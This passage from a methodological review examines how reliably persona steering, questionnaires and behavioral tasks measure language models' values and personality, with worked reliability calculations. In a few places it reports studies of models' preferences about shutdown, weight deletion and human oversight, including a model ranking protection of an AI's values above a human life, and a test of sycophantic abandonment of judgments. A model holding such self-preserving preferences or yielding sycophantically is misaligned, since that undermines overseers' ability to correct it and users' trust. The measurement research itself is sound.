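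Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, found a similar pattern for values. They gave about 1,200 personas positions on two value dimensions, based on real people's answers to the World Values Survey. Each persona then took part in about six conversations on topics such as retirement age and automation, and another language model judged which values it expressed. By the stricter of two criteria, only 1.9 percent of the personas drifted with GPT-4o, 3.9 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4 percent with Gemma 4 E4B. These figures probably understate the drift, because Atif and colleagues compared the first two conversations with the complete history, which includes those two.

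More than half of the personas had not expressed their assigned values initially. When Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details from the prompts of 82 personas, the share that expressed their assigned values rose from 44 to 71 percent for GPT-4o. Low drift may therefore mean only that a model keeps expressing the wrong values.

### Drift without steering

For unsteered models, the main question is whether a conversation shifts all their scores in the same direction. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), six models held 60-message conversations with copies of themselves and then rated how good, safe, enticing and alive the world is. Their average scores rose on all four scales, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same.

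Lopez-Sola and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between scores on original and paraphrased items, pooling 32 averages from eight models and four scales. Every model scored highest on "enticing", so part of the correlation reflects a profile that the models share, and the figure does not by itself show near-perfect reliability.

Ding and colleagues found that models can differ greatly in how far they drift. They had a judge rate, on a scale from 0 to 3, how assistant-like 23 models' answers were after a long coding session and after meaningless text of the same length. In an extension from September 2026, the coding session lowered Claude Opus 5's rating by 1.20 points but barely changed GPT-6's. Across 57 sessions, drift was already present at the first checkpoint and did not grow, unlike the gradual decline that Kovač and colleagues saw in Mixtral. The size of the effect is uncertain,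 since judges disagreed even about its average direction.

The topic of conversation also matters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked the activations of three open models during conversations. Coding and other practical tasks kept the models close to their default persona, but emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. The five topics in Kovač's original experiment are mostly small practical tasks, so its figures may overstate the stability of a model that people confide in.

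### When a shift with context is appropriate

Kovač and colleagues distinguish wanted effects of context, such as a prompt to play Gandalf changing the answers, from unwanted ones, such as a game of chess changing them. But they point out that which effects are wanted depends on how the model is used. Someone who simulates a population needs a model that takes on each character's values, while a developer who worries about misuse may want an assistant to keep its own values even when told to play a villain.

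Changes in value scores are harder to classify as error after the conversations in Atif and colleagues' experiment. The personas reflected after each conversation on whether to revise their values, so the simulation allowed them to change their minds after a good argument. Such a change is a result in a study of persuasion, but it is error when testing the claim that the steering prompt fixes a persona's values whatever others say. Similarly, a model that has just heard how family customs harmed a user may have good reason to express less enthusiasm for tradition.

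Repeating a conversation helps to separate steering targets' reactions to its topic from random noise. Suppose the targets' scores correlate 0.70 between two independently generated chats about chess, but only 0.43 between a chat about chess and one about another topic. The difference, 0.27, is the share of the variance that comes from targets reproducibly reacting differently to chess. The remaining 0.30 (1 − 0.70) is noise, whatever claim the scores are used to support.

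The reliability is 0.70 for a claim about values after chess, but 0.43 for a claim about values after everyday chats in general, because the reaction to chess then counts as error even though it is reproducible. Averaging over five chats about chess would raise the general reliability only to 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.27 + 0.06), or 0.57, compared with 0.79 for one chat on each of five topics.

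## Steering experiments scored with more than one instrument

Kovač and colleagues followed steered personas through several chats but scored their values with a single questionnaire. Other researchers have scored the same steered models with two or more instruments, and the agreement they found ranges from almost perfect to none. Most did not measure how noisy their scores were, so a high correlation may include shared error, and a low one may reflect noise alone.

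### Two inventories with the same answer format

Two personality inventories agreed most closely. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the IPIP-NEO and the Big Five Inventory had an average correlation of 0.90 across the five traits for both GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, an older Google model. The average was between 0.59 and 0.87 for nine other instruction-tuned models, 0.28 for Mistral 7B Instruct, and close to zero for every base model. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), reached the same main conclusions.

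The prompts in this experiment steered the models only loosely. Each contained one of 50 short biographies, such as one about a person who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter, and none specified a trait level. The researchers combined every biography with five introductions to the items and five ways of presenting the answer scale, and used the resulting 1,250 prompts for both inventories.

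This can inflate the correlation, because it is computed across all 1,250 prompts instead of the 50 biographies. If a model gives higher answers on a scale from A to E than on one from 1 to 5, it probably does so in both inventories, and the shift then counts as agreement. Suppose the biographies account for 30 percent of the variance in each inventory's scores, the wording for 50 percent and random noise for 20 percent. If biography and wording affect both inventories equally, the inventories correlate 0.80 when their wordings match but only 0.30 when the wordings are drawn separately.

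We don't know how large this effect was. For reliability, Serapio-García and colleagues report only Cronbach's alpha and two similar coefficients. These were in the mid to high 0.90s for Flan-PaLM 62B, but they don't capture any shift that affects all the answers alike. Anyone could make a better estimate by pairing a biography's IPIP-NEO score in one wording with its Big Five Inventory score in another, since each biography appears in 25 wordings and the team has published the responses.

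The correlations between different traits also suggest that the inventories' scores reflect more than the five traits. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, scores for the same trait correlated 0.84, while scores for different traits correlated about 0.56 on average, ignoring the sign. For GPT-4o, the average for different traits was about 0.42. The Big Five are only weakly related in people, so shared wording, response bias or socially desirable answers may account for part of the agreement between the inventories.

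Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. The base model PaLM 62B had alphas from −0.55 to 0.67, and its scores on the two inventories correlated at 0.05. Scores this inconsistent would probably show a correlation near zero even if both inventories were valid.

In a second experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues steered models toward nine levels of each trait by describing them with 104 adjectives, modified by qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". In 11 of 12 models, the intended level had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 with the IPIP-NEO score.

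Such prompts would make agreement between inventories easy to achieve. One of the adjectives for high extraversion is "talkative", and the Big Five Inventory contains the item "I see myself as someone who is talkative". A model told that it is extremely talkative can answer this item by repeating its instructions. The nine levels also spread the targets widely, so the agreement might not hold for models that differ only slightly.

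### Three ways to score the same persona

Instruments with different formats provide a harder test. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, scored personas on six narrow traits, among them assertiveness, respectfulness and creative imagination. They used three instruments:

- a questionnaire with three items per trait
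- a scenario test with five items per trait, in which each possible action has a fixed score
- three open questions per trait, with another language model judging the answers

Four open-weight models played 75 well-known characters and public figures and two sets of 100 anonymous users, with each user reconstructed from a single chatbot conversation. The instruments' scores for the same trait correlated at 0.73 on average for the well-known personas, and at 0.69 and 0.61 for the two sets of users.

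To find out whether the instruments also keep the traits apart, Zhang and colleagues used the multitrait-multimethod comparison, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. It requires several traits, each scored by several methods. Take assertiveness as scored by the questionnaire and by the scenarios. The correlation between these two scores has to pass three tests, and the percentages show how often the correlations for the well-known personas did so:

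- It must be significantly above zero (99 percent).
- It must exceed the correlations between assertiveness on one instrument and the other traits on the other instrument (79 percent).
- It must exceed the correlations between assertiveness and the other traits on the same instrument (71 percent).

For the well-known personas, 68 percent of the combinations of trait and instrument pair passed all three tests, compared with 75 and 63 percent for the two sets of users.

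Noise can cause a failure even when both instruments are valid. Suppose two instruments measure assertiveness and respectfulness with no distortion except noise, and the traits' true correlation is 0.30. Within each instrument, a response bias makes the errors on the two traits correlate at 0.80. If every score has a reliability of 0.80, assertiveness correlates at 0.80 across instruments, while the two traits correlate at 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.40 within one instrument. Assertiveness passes because the cross-instrument correlation is higher. If the reliability is 0.50, the cross-instrument correlation falls to 0.50 and the within-instrument correlation rises to 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55, so assertiveness fails even though the instruments still measure the same traits.

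The failures were concentrated in a few traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every time in all three sets of personas. For the well-known personas, creative imagination passed the second test in 33 percent of cases and the third in 18 percent. Part of the reason may be that creative imagination and intellectual curiosity both belong to the broad trait of openness, while the other four traits each belong to a different broad trait. Related traits are harder to separate, so creative imagination faced a stricter test than respectfulness.

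### Could judge noise explain the weaker agreement?

Zhang and colleagues did not estimate the reliability of any of the three instruments, but they had each persona complete the questionnaire five times, with the items in a new order each time. For the well-known personas, 61 percent of the trait scores were identical in all five runs, and the average gap between the highest and lowest score was 0.22 points on the five-point scale. Rerunning the questionnaire therefore adds little noise. But the model received each item in a separate call, so the new order changed nothing unless earlier answers remained visible. The wording of the items and the persona prompt also stayed the same.

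Each persona took the scenario test once and wrote each open answer once. The judge scored each open answer three times. Averaging the three scores reduces the randomness in the judge's ratings, but not the variation between the answers a persona might have written.

In all three sets, the questionnaire agreed better with the scenarios than with the open answers. The correlations were 0.80 and 0.71 for the well-known personas, 0.79 and 0.67 for one set of users, and 0.69 and 0.59 for the other. Zhang and colleagues point out that judge noise would produce this pattern. The ceiling formula shows how much noise it would take. If the questionnaire's true correlation with the other two instruments is the same, the ratio of their reliabilities is the square of the ratio of the observed correlations:

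(0.71 / 0.80)² = 0.79

The open answers would need to be 79 percent as reliable as the scenarios, for example 0.71 against 0.90. For the users, the figures are 72 and 73 percent. Differences of this size are plausible, and the judge may not be the only cause, because each trait has only three open questions but five scenarios. By the Spearman–Brown formula, cutting a five-item score with a reliability of 0.70 to three items of the same quality would lower its reliability to 0.58, which is 83 percent of the original.

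Two other judge models rescored the answers, and the correlations changed by only 0.019 on average, so the results don't depend on the peculiarities of one judge. The judges could still be unreliable, since two equally noisy judges would also produce similar correlations. Measuring reliability would require correlating the judges' scores for the same answers and having each persona answer every question at least twice.

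Agreement between the questionnaire and the scenarios depended heavily on the type of persona prompt. For creative imagination, the two correlated at 0.91 when the prompt stated the persona's trait levels, but only at 0.48 to 0.59 with the other four types of prompt, such as the persona's name or a transcript of things it had said. Stating the levels probably spreads the personas further apart and so raises the reliability of both scores. It also gives the model the same information that both instruments are meant to measure. Without reliability estimates, we can't tell how much each effect contributed.

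Agreement between instruments also doesn't mean that the steering reached its target. For the well-known personas, Zhang and colleagues could compare the results with user votes on the website Personality Database. When the prompt contained only a transcript, the questionnaire and the scenarios correlated 0.81 for real people and 0.68 for fictional characters, but the questionnaire correlated only about 0.30 with the votes. The votes are noisy and concern broad traits, so one would not expect a perfect match. Still, if a model misreads a transcript, the same error will affect its answers on every test, and averaging over configurations won't reveal it.

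### Steadier self-reports, unchanged behavior

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared what models report about themselves with what they do. The researchers also gave each questionnaire in two separate sessions, which makes it possible to estimate its reliability.

They steered 11 models with 30 personas, among them "a former Olympic discus thrower" and "a TV show set designer". For comparison, they ran the models without personas and varied only the temperature, the random seed and a generic system prompt. Every model completed the Big Five Inventory and four behavioral tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of whether the model abandons a moral judgment when someone disagrees (sycophancy), a test of how well its confidence matches its accuracy (honesty), and a test of stereotyped word associations (implicit bias).

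The table gives the correlation between a model's trait scores in the two sessions, pooled over models. It also gives the average standard deviation of a model's scores within one session.

| Trait | Correlation, no personas | Correlation, personas | Standard deviation, no personas | Standard deviation, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Extraversion | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
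| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Neuroticism | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With personas, these correlations are reliabilities, but only across repeated sessions, because the wording of the personas and items did not change. They rose because the personas spread out the scores. Without personas, nearly all of the variance in openness (0.21², or 0.044) was noise. With personas, the variance was 0.36², or 0.13, and 39 percent of that, or 0.051, was noise. The noise therefore stayed about the same, while the reproducible variance rose from almost nothing to 0.08. The personas describe interests and occupations, which indicate a good deal about openness but little about how diligent or anxious someone is. If Kocielnik and colleagues had steered directly toward conscientiousness, its reliability might have been much higher.

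Alpha did not show how unreliable these scores were. With personas, conscientiousness had an average alpha of 0.82, as high as in people, but a correlation of only 0.06 between sessions. The inventory presents its 44 items as a single block, which makes many answers more likely to shift together. The correlations between sessions suggest that, for most of the Big Five traits, noise could explain the failure to predict behavior, although Kocielnik and colleagues cite the high alphas as evidence that it does not.

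### What follows when reliability rises and agreement does not

If noise is the main reason self-reports and behavior disagree, a more reliable self-report should agree better with behavior. Suppose a behavioral score has a reliability of 0.45. When the reliability of self-reported openness rises from 0.01 to 0.61, the ceiling on the correlation between the two scores rises from 0.07 to 0.52. If the true correlation is 0.80, the observed correlation should rise from about 0.05 to 0.42. If it stays near zero, and the behavioral score has not become less reliable, the two instruments disagree for reasons other than noise.

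Agreement did stay flat. When the questionnaire and the task were given in separate sessions, none of the four correlations that Kocielnik and colleagues report for Big Five traits exceeded 0.07 in either direction, with or without personas. But none of the four involves openness. For each task, they selected the trait that had best predicted behavior without personas, which was neuroticism for the card game and sycophancy, conscientiousness for honesty, and agreeableness for implicit bias. With reliabilities of 0.06 to 0.17, these traits could have correlated only weakly with any measure. The highest possible correlation between conscientiousness and honesty would be √(0.06 × 0.45), or 0.16.

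In shared sessions, where the model could still see its own answers, the correlation between openness and risk-taking rose from 0.06 to 0.21 with personas. This increase was not significant in the main analysis but was in a second one. Openness's correlation with honesty fell from 0.07 to −0.08, and its correlation with implicit bias rose from −0.03 to 0.09. These correlations are small for a trait with a reliability of 0.61, which suggests genuine disagreement, but the behavioral scores may also have been noisy.

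A second questionnaire gives clearer evidence. It is based on the theory of planned behavior, in which a person's attitudes and intentions toward a specific action predict that action. For the card game, one item covers whether the model intends to flip cards carefully. Attitude scores were fairly reliable without personas (0.62) and more so with them (0.76). Yet in separate sessions, the correlation between attitude and honest behavior fell from 0.53 to 0.38 with personas. Noise in the questionnaire can't explain this fall, because the questionnaire became more reliable. Either the personas weakened the true relation or they made the behavior less reliable. Kocielnik and colleagues report the reliability of behavior only for the runs without personas, so we can't yet tell which.

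For those runs, we can calculate a rough ceiling for each task. The first two columns of numbers show each measure's correlation with itself across sessions.

| Task | Questionnaire | Behavior | Ceiling | Observed agreement in separate sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Risk-taking | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.71 | −0.66 |
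| Sycophancy | 0.59 | −0.02 | none | −0.07 |

For honesty, the correlation between instruments was 0.53, which is 88 percent of the ceiling set by noise, so noise accounts for most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. For implicit bias, the instruments clearly disagreed, with a correlation almost as negative as the noise allows. When a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, its word associations tended to be more stereotyped.

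The formula gives no ceiling for sycophancy, but in Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 the behavior reversed in a regular way between sessions, with a correlation of about −0.9. In one of the two sessions, the model had just answered questions about independent judgment or deference, and those questions influenced what it did next. Even the Big Five Inventory, which does not mention the tasks, changed behavior. After completing it, models abandoned their judgments in 17 percent of cases instead of 55 percent and turned over 13.2 cards on average instead of 8.9. Measuring the reliability of sycophancy would require running the task twice with no questionnaire before it.

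These ceilings are also rough because each correlation combines questions about two contrasting policies, such as caution and risk-seeking in the card game. For every task except the card game, the scores form two separate clusters, one for each policy. The correlations therefore mostly reflect how a model responds to the two policies, and are weaker evidence of whether differences between steering targets carry over from the questionnaire to behavior.

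### When half the scores reach the top of the scale

The reliability of 0.61 for openness needs a further qualification, because 48 percent of openness scores were at the top of the scale when models with personas took the inventory in a separate session. The inventory can't distinguish between two personas that both score 5, even if they differ in openness. If their behavior reflects that difference, the correlation between inventory scores and behavior falls.

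Scores at the top of the scale can also look more reliable than they are. If a persona's openness is well above the level the highest answer represents, ordinary noise won't bring its score below 5, so it gets the same score every time. Part of the 0.61 may therefore come from the inventory reliably separating the personas at the top from the rest, without ranking those at the top.

If scores would follow a normal distribution on an unlimited scale, but the real scale records the upper half of them as its maximum value, their correlation with behavior falls by only about 14 percent, for example from 0.50 to 0.43. A limited scale alone would therefore not reduce a strong correlation to almost nothing.

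This calculation assumes that about half of each model's scores are at the top of the scale. The 48 percent is an average over 11 models, and in some of them nearly all the personas may score 5. Those models would provide almost no evidence about agreement, because a correlation can't be measured without differences between scores. Researchers should report the share of scores at each end of the scale separately for every model. If either share is high, they can steer less strongly or add items that fewer personas would fully endorse. Averaging over more configurations won't help, since a persona that scores 5 in every wording still has an average of 5.

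### Steering through activations

A persona prompt may share words with the items that follow it. Activation steering avoids this because it leaves the prompt unchanged. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector for each of five moral foundations, including care, loyalty and authority, by contrasting roughly 200 short scenarios about that foundation with other scenarios. They added the vectors to 14 open models at different strengths and gave the models the MFQ-2, a revised version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

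In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose almost linearly with steering strength. Vectors that Yu and colleagues found with scenarios therefore also change answers to a questionnaire, which is a form of agreement between instruments. The fit is close partly because they chose the layer for each vector by how regularly the scores responded to it. The vectors also changed scores on the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and on a question about political ideology, as moral psychology predicts. A general tendency to agree with questionnaire items is therefore a less likely explanation, because it would raise the ratings of all the portraits alike.

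Yu and colleagues calculated each score from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, so random sampling adds no noise. Their design can't show how much the wording matters. If the items are worded the same way at every steering strength, the responses can lie on a nearly perfect line even though another wording might give a different slope or put the five foundations in a different order.

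A linear response to the strength of one steering vector can't show whether two instruments agree. If two scores both change linearly with that strength, they correlate at exactly +1 or −1 across strengths, whatever they measure. For example, if an authority vector raised both authority scores and reply length linearly, the two would correlate perfectly. To test agreement, a researcher needs targets that differ in more than strength, such as many vectors for different values or several independently built vectors for each value.

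The same relative strength can also spread scores much more in one model than in another. In the base version of Mistral 7B, the questionnaire score changed by 0.13 points per unit of steering strength, compared with 2.62 points in the instruction-tuned version. Yu and colleagues found that the models kept their general abilities up to a strength of about 0.20 in either direction. Over that range, the score would change by 0.05 points in the base version and 1.05 points in the tuned one. If the steering targets were spread evenly over this range and rewording added an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the reliability would be below 0.01 for the base version and about 0.70 for the tuned one. Instruction tuning had the opposite effect on the Qwen models, making them two to four times less responsive to the vectors.

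How researchers compute the vectors also matters. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) compared seven steering methods on 20 values from Schwartz's theory. Four build their vectors from the model's activations on contrasting answers, and the other three search for a vector that produces the desired output. The two groups were about equally good at steering a model toward a chosen value.

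The methods differed in how their vectors for different values were related. Schwartz's theory predicts that vectors for compatible values point in similar directions and vectors for conflicting values point in opposite directions. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation between predicted and actual similarities reached 0.51 for the best activation-based method, but only 0.03 to 0.12 for the three output-based methods. Methods that matched the theory better also had more orderly side effects, in that steering toward one value strengthened compatible values and weakened conflicting ones.

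These side effects can change how well two instruments agree. Suppose a tradition vector also makes a model value conformity more, as Schwartz's theory would predict. This would barely affect scores on a scenario test in which tradition competes with novelty, but it would lower the tradition score on one in which tradition competes with conformity. The same two tests might agree under a different steering method that doesn't affect conformity. So agreement between two instruments under one steering method is weak evidence that they will agree under another.

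Noise might also explain the near-zero correlations for the output-based methods. If a search finds a different vector each time it runs, the similarities between its vectors will be mostly random and can't match any theory well. Abootorabi and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from new examples and from paraphrases, then recalculated how well they fit the theory. Comparing the old and new vectors for the same value would be a more direct check. If they point in very different directions, the method is unreliable, and each vector should count as a separate replicate.

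## Studies that cross models, instruments and repeated runs

Most of these experiments used two or three instruments and did not repeat each one often enough to show whether a low correlation came from noise or from disagreement between the instruments. A researcher can separate the two by giving every instrument to every model several times. Researchers usually analyze such data with generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed from the 1960s on. Rast and Clayson (2026) explain in *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement* that classical test theory puts everything except the true score into one error term, while generalizability theory splits the error by source.

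### Variance components in a small grid

The invented grid below shows scores from 0 to 10 for three steered models, each run twice on a questionnaire and twice on a scenario test for tradition.

| Steering target | Questionnaire, run 1 | Questionnaire, run 2 | Scenarios, run 1 | Scenarios, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Security | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Stimulation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

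A variance component is the variance that one source adds to a single score. Three of them matter here:

- Runs. The two runs in each cell lie one point above and one point below their mean, which is a variance of 2.
- Target by instrument. The questionnaire puts the tradition target four points above the security target (9 against 5), but the scenario test puts them level at 5. This is an interaction: the gap between two targets depends on the instrument. Without it, every target would score one point above its own mean on the questionnaire and one point below it on the scenarios. Four of the six cell means miss that prediction by a point. Their squares add up to 4, and only two of the deviations are free to vary, so the variance is 2. Run noise accounts for 1 of this, because each cell mean averages two runs, which leaves a component of 1.
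- Target. The targets' overall means are 7, 5 and 3, with a variance of 4. The interaction contributes 1/2 of this and run noise 2/4, so the component is 3.

The questionnaire scores are also two points higher on average, which doesn't matter for correlations.

Two single runs of the same instrument should correlate at (3 + 1) / (3 + 1 + 2), or 0.67, because they share both the target differences and that instrument's own way of ordering the targets. Single runs of the two different instruments share only the target differences, so they should correlate at 3 / 6, or 0.50. Averaging over unlimited runs would remove the noise and raise the correlation between instruments to 3 / 4, or 0.75. In this example, noise therefore lowers that correlation by 0.25, and disagreement between the instruments lowers it by another 0.25.

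The generalizability coefficient applies the same logic to scores averaged over *n* instruments with *k* runs each:

*G* = V(target) / [V(target) + V(target × instrument) / *n* + V(run) / (*n* × *k*)]

For the whole grid, *G* is 3 / (3 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.75. These averages should therefore correlate at roughly 0.75 with the averages from two new instruments of the same kind. After estimating the components, a researcher can also use the formula to predict *G* with more instruments or more runs.

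### When a new prompt is a new instrument

The analysis depends on whether the researcher treats a changed prompt as a rewording of the same instrument or as a different instrument. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' English, treats prompts as interchangeable if they measure the same construct, meaning the attribute the score is supposed to reflect. Prompts that convey the same scoring rules in different words are interchangeable, but a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) more specifically requires interchangeable prompts to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode.

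Under these rules, telling a model to "read each description carefully" before the Schwartz portraits counts as a new wording, while telling it to judge how the person would behave at work counts as a new instrument. Messing also counts asking the model to reason before it picks an answer as a new instrument.

Kishore uses simulated ratings of 120 written requests to show how this classification affects a reliability figure. Three models each used four versions of the instructions and rated every request five times with each version. Reruns of the same model and prompt agreed almost perfectly, with a median of 0.93 on a standard agreement index. When differences between prompts and between models counted as error, the generalizability coefficient of a single rating was only 0.74. Five runs of one model and prompt raised it to 0.78, while four ratings from two prompts and two models raised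 it to 0.88 with one fewer rating.

Those figures reflect the variances Kishore put into the simulation. Finding out whether real value instruments behave this way requires a study that crosses them with models and repeated runs.

### Five instruments for the same preferences

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, did this for preferences that matter to the welfare of AI systems. Published studies of such preferences contradict one another, and no two of them had used the same outcomes, models and instrument. Hung therefore kept the outcomes and models fixed and changed only the instrument. The 15 outcomes included shutdown, deletion of the model's weights, repetitive work, criticism, human oversight and the freedom to leave a distressing conversation. Eight unsteered models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, rated each outcome five times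 through each of five instruments:

- a forced choice between two described states of the world
- a ramp on which the model can collect points at a rising cost, with the cost given in numbers, so that the score is the level at which it stops
- the same kind of ramp with the cost described in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome the model would trade for another
- a prediction of a choice the model is about to make

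These scores have different units, so Hung standardized them separately for each pair of model and instrument. This removes any overall tendency to accept or reject outcomes and leaves only the model's profile, meaning which outcomes it accepts more readily than others.

The analysis needs a score in every cell, and three models had missing scores. Claude refused 18.4 percent of the questions, Hermes hit the length limit on 32.4 percent of its responses, and Llama's answers were often malformed. Hung dropped all three, so the components are based on GPT, Gemini, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek.

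Part of each profile is common to all the models, which may, for example, all accept criticism more readily than shutdown. The differences between models appear in three components. The model-by-outcome component, 0.0279, covers differences that persist across instruments. The three-way component (model by instrument by outcome), 0.1963, covers differences that appear with one instrument and not with others. The variance between repeated runs was 0.3279. Leaving out run noise, the share that depends on the instrument is

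0.1963 / (0.0279 + 0.1963) = 87.6 percent

Such a share could be above zero even if all five instruments measured the same thing, because some are less precise than others. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which a single profile per model determined the answers to every instrument. The share averaged 27.8 percent in these simulations, its 95th percentile was 36.5 percent, and it never exceeded 44.2 percent. The real share is about twice the highest simulated one, so unequal precision doesn't explain it.

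### Noise or disagreement?

Hung doesn't report how well two instruments would correlate, but we can calculate it from the components as we did for the small grid. For one outcome, the result is the expected correlation across models, which is the equivalent of cross-instrument agreement with unsteered models in place of steering targets.

Two single runs of the same instrument would correlate at 0.2242 / 0.5521, or 0.41, on average. This is the reliability of one run, so it is also the ceiling on the correlation between single runs of two equally reliable instruments. Single runs of two different instruments would correlate at only 0.0279 / 0.5521, or 0.05, instead of the 0.41 expected if noise between runs were the only source of disagreement.

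Averaging over five runs raises an instrument's correlation with itself to 0.77, but raises the correlation between two instruments to only 0.10. Without any run noise, the correlation between the two instruments would be 0.12. More runs therefore make each instrument's scores steadier but hardly improve agreement between instruments.

Single outcomes can differ greatly from this average. Hung also published separate components for each outcome, from which we can calculate the same correlations:

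| Outcome | Same instrument, one run each | Two instruments, one run each | Two instruments, five runs each | Two instruments, no run noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Human oversight | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Criticism | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Shutdown | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Weight deletion | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For criticism, noise hides moderate agreement between the instruments, so a researcher who ran each one once would wrongly conclude that they measure different things. For weight deletion, the scores are the most reproducible in the table, but the instruments don't agree at all. High reliability between runs is therefore weak evidence that a second instrument would agree.

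### How many instruments a stable profile needs

With five instruments run five times each, the generalizability coefficient of a model's profile is 0.348. Hung used the variance components to predict the coefficient for other designs. Increasing the runs per instrument from five to ten would raise it to 0.378, while increasing the instruments from five to ten would raise it to 0.516. Twenty instruments run once each would also reach 0.516, with fewer total runs than the actual study. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments with five runs each.

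That projection assumes the five instruments are random draws from a large pool of similar ones, but the correlations between them suggest they are not. Hung averaged the profiles over all eight models and correlated the averages. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the two ramps at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at −0.29 with the ramp in words and at 0.01 with the ramp in numbers. If new instruments came from these two families, 33 more of them would mostly repeat what the first five had measured.

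Because Hung averaged over models, these correlations compare the order of the 15 outcomes within a typical model's profile, while the 0.12 compares models on one outcome. Two instruments could correlate at 0.99 on the order of outcomes and still give different results for which model is most averse to shutdown.

Hung considers whether the −0.29 could come from a sign error in the ramp in words, whose favorable end had to be newly written. An error across the whole scale seems unlikely, because correcting it would change that ramp's correlation with the other ramp from 0.86 to −0.86. An error in the favorable items alone remains possible.

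### How firm the result is

The 87.6 percent figure doesn't depend on any single part of the study. It stayed between 78.4 and 93.4 percent when Hung left out each model or instrument in turn, and fell to 77.7 percent without four outcomes that fit one of the ramps badly. Leaving out either Gemini or the trade-off question changes the figure little. This matters because Hung kept Gemini in the analysis although 96 percent of its answers to that question were exactly zero, and standardizing such scores produces a profile from a few stray answers.

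Each instrument had only one wording, which is a more serious problem. If a paraphrase of the forced choice would have reordered the models, that effect is part of the three-way component and counts as disagreement between instruments. Wording would have to explain about 96 percent of the component for the true correlation between instruments to be 0.80. A more realistic guess uses the single-prompt reliability of 0.46 from Nguyen and Ahmad's survey question about abortion. If one wording were as reliable here, the correlation between instruments would be 0.0279 / (0.46 × 0.2242), or 0.27, instead of 0.12.

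Five models are also very few. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calculated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 for a handful of models on four safety benchmarks, with a 95 percent interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Hung gives no interval for the 0.348. A standard calculation from the published degrees of freedom gives roughly 0.03 to 0.58, and the upper end corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27 between two instruments without run noise. If that were the true value and the wording were as unreliable as in the abortion example, the correlation could be nearly 0.6. The instruments probably disagree, but we can't tell from the components how strongly.

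Hung also asked every question in a single context, as a bare prompt. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) found that context can matter more than wording. The study had five unsteered models choose between countries, and between outcomes such as money and lives saved, either in a plain question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the writing task shifted the country preferences significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons, compared with 3 of 30 for paraphrasing and 8 of 150 for changing the temperature.

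The models' rankings of 50 outcomes correlated at 0.96 on average between tasks, because outcomes as different as nuclear war and a gift of money keep their order in almost any context. Finer judgments varied considerably. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other differed by a factor of 2.47 between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none during the other tasks.

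Using a single context can bias Hung's result in either direction. If a model reacts to the bare prompt in the same way with every instrument, its reaction counts as a stable preference and inflates the agreement between instruments. If the reaction depends on the instrument, it counts as disagreement between them.

The absence of steering probably matters most for anyone applying these figures to steered models. The profiles of the five remaining models, averaged over instruments, correlated at 0.62 to 0.95 with one another, so there was little difference between models for the instruments to detect. If steering made the lasting differences about three times as large, raising their variance tenfold to 0.279, and left the other components unchanged, two instruments would correlate at 0.35 with one run each and at 0.52 with five. A coefficient of 0.80 would then take four instruments instead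 of 38. The gain would be smaller if steering also increased the three-way component, which could happen, for example, if a prompt changed questionnaire answers more than choices.

### Votes and dollar amounts

Economists have long known that people value the same thing differently depending on how they are asked. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) tests for the same effect in unsteered language models, using a published survey about water quality. The model advises a household on whether to support a cleanup paid for by an annual tax. In the referendum format, it votes yes or no at ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000, with ten independent draws at each level. In the open-ended format, it names the highest tax the household should accept.

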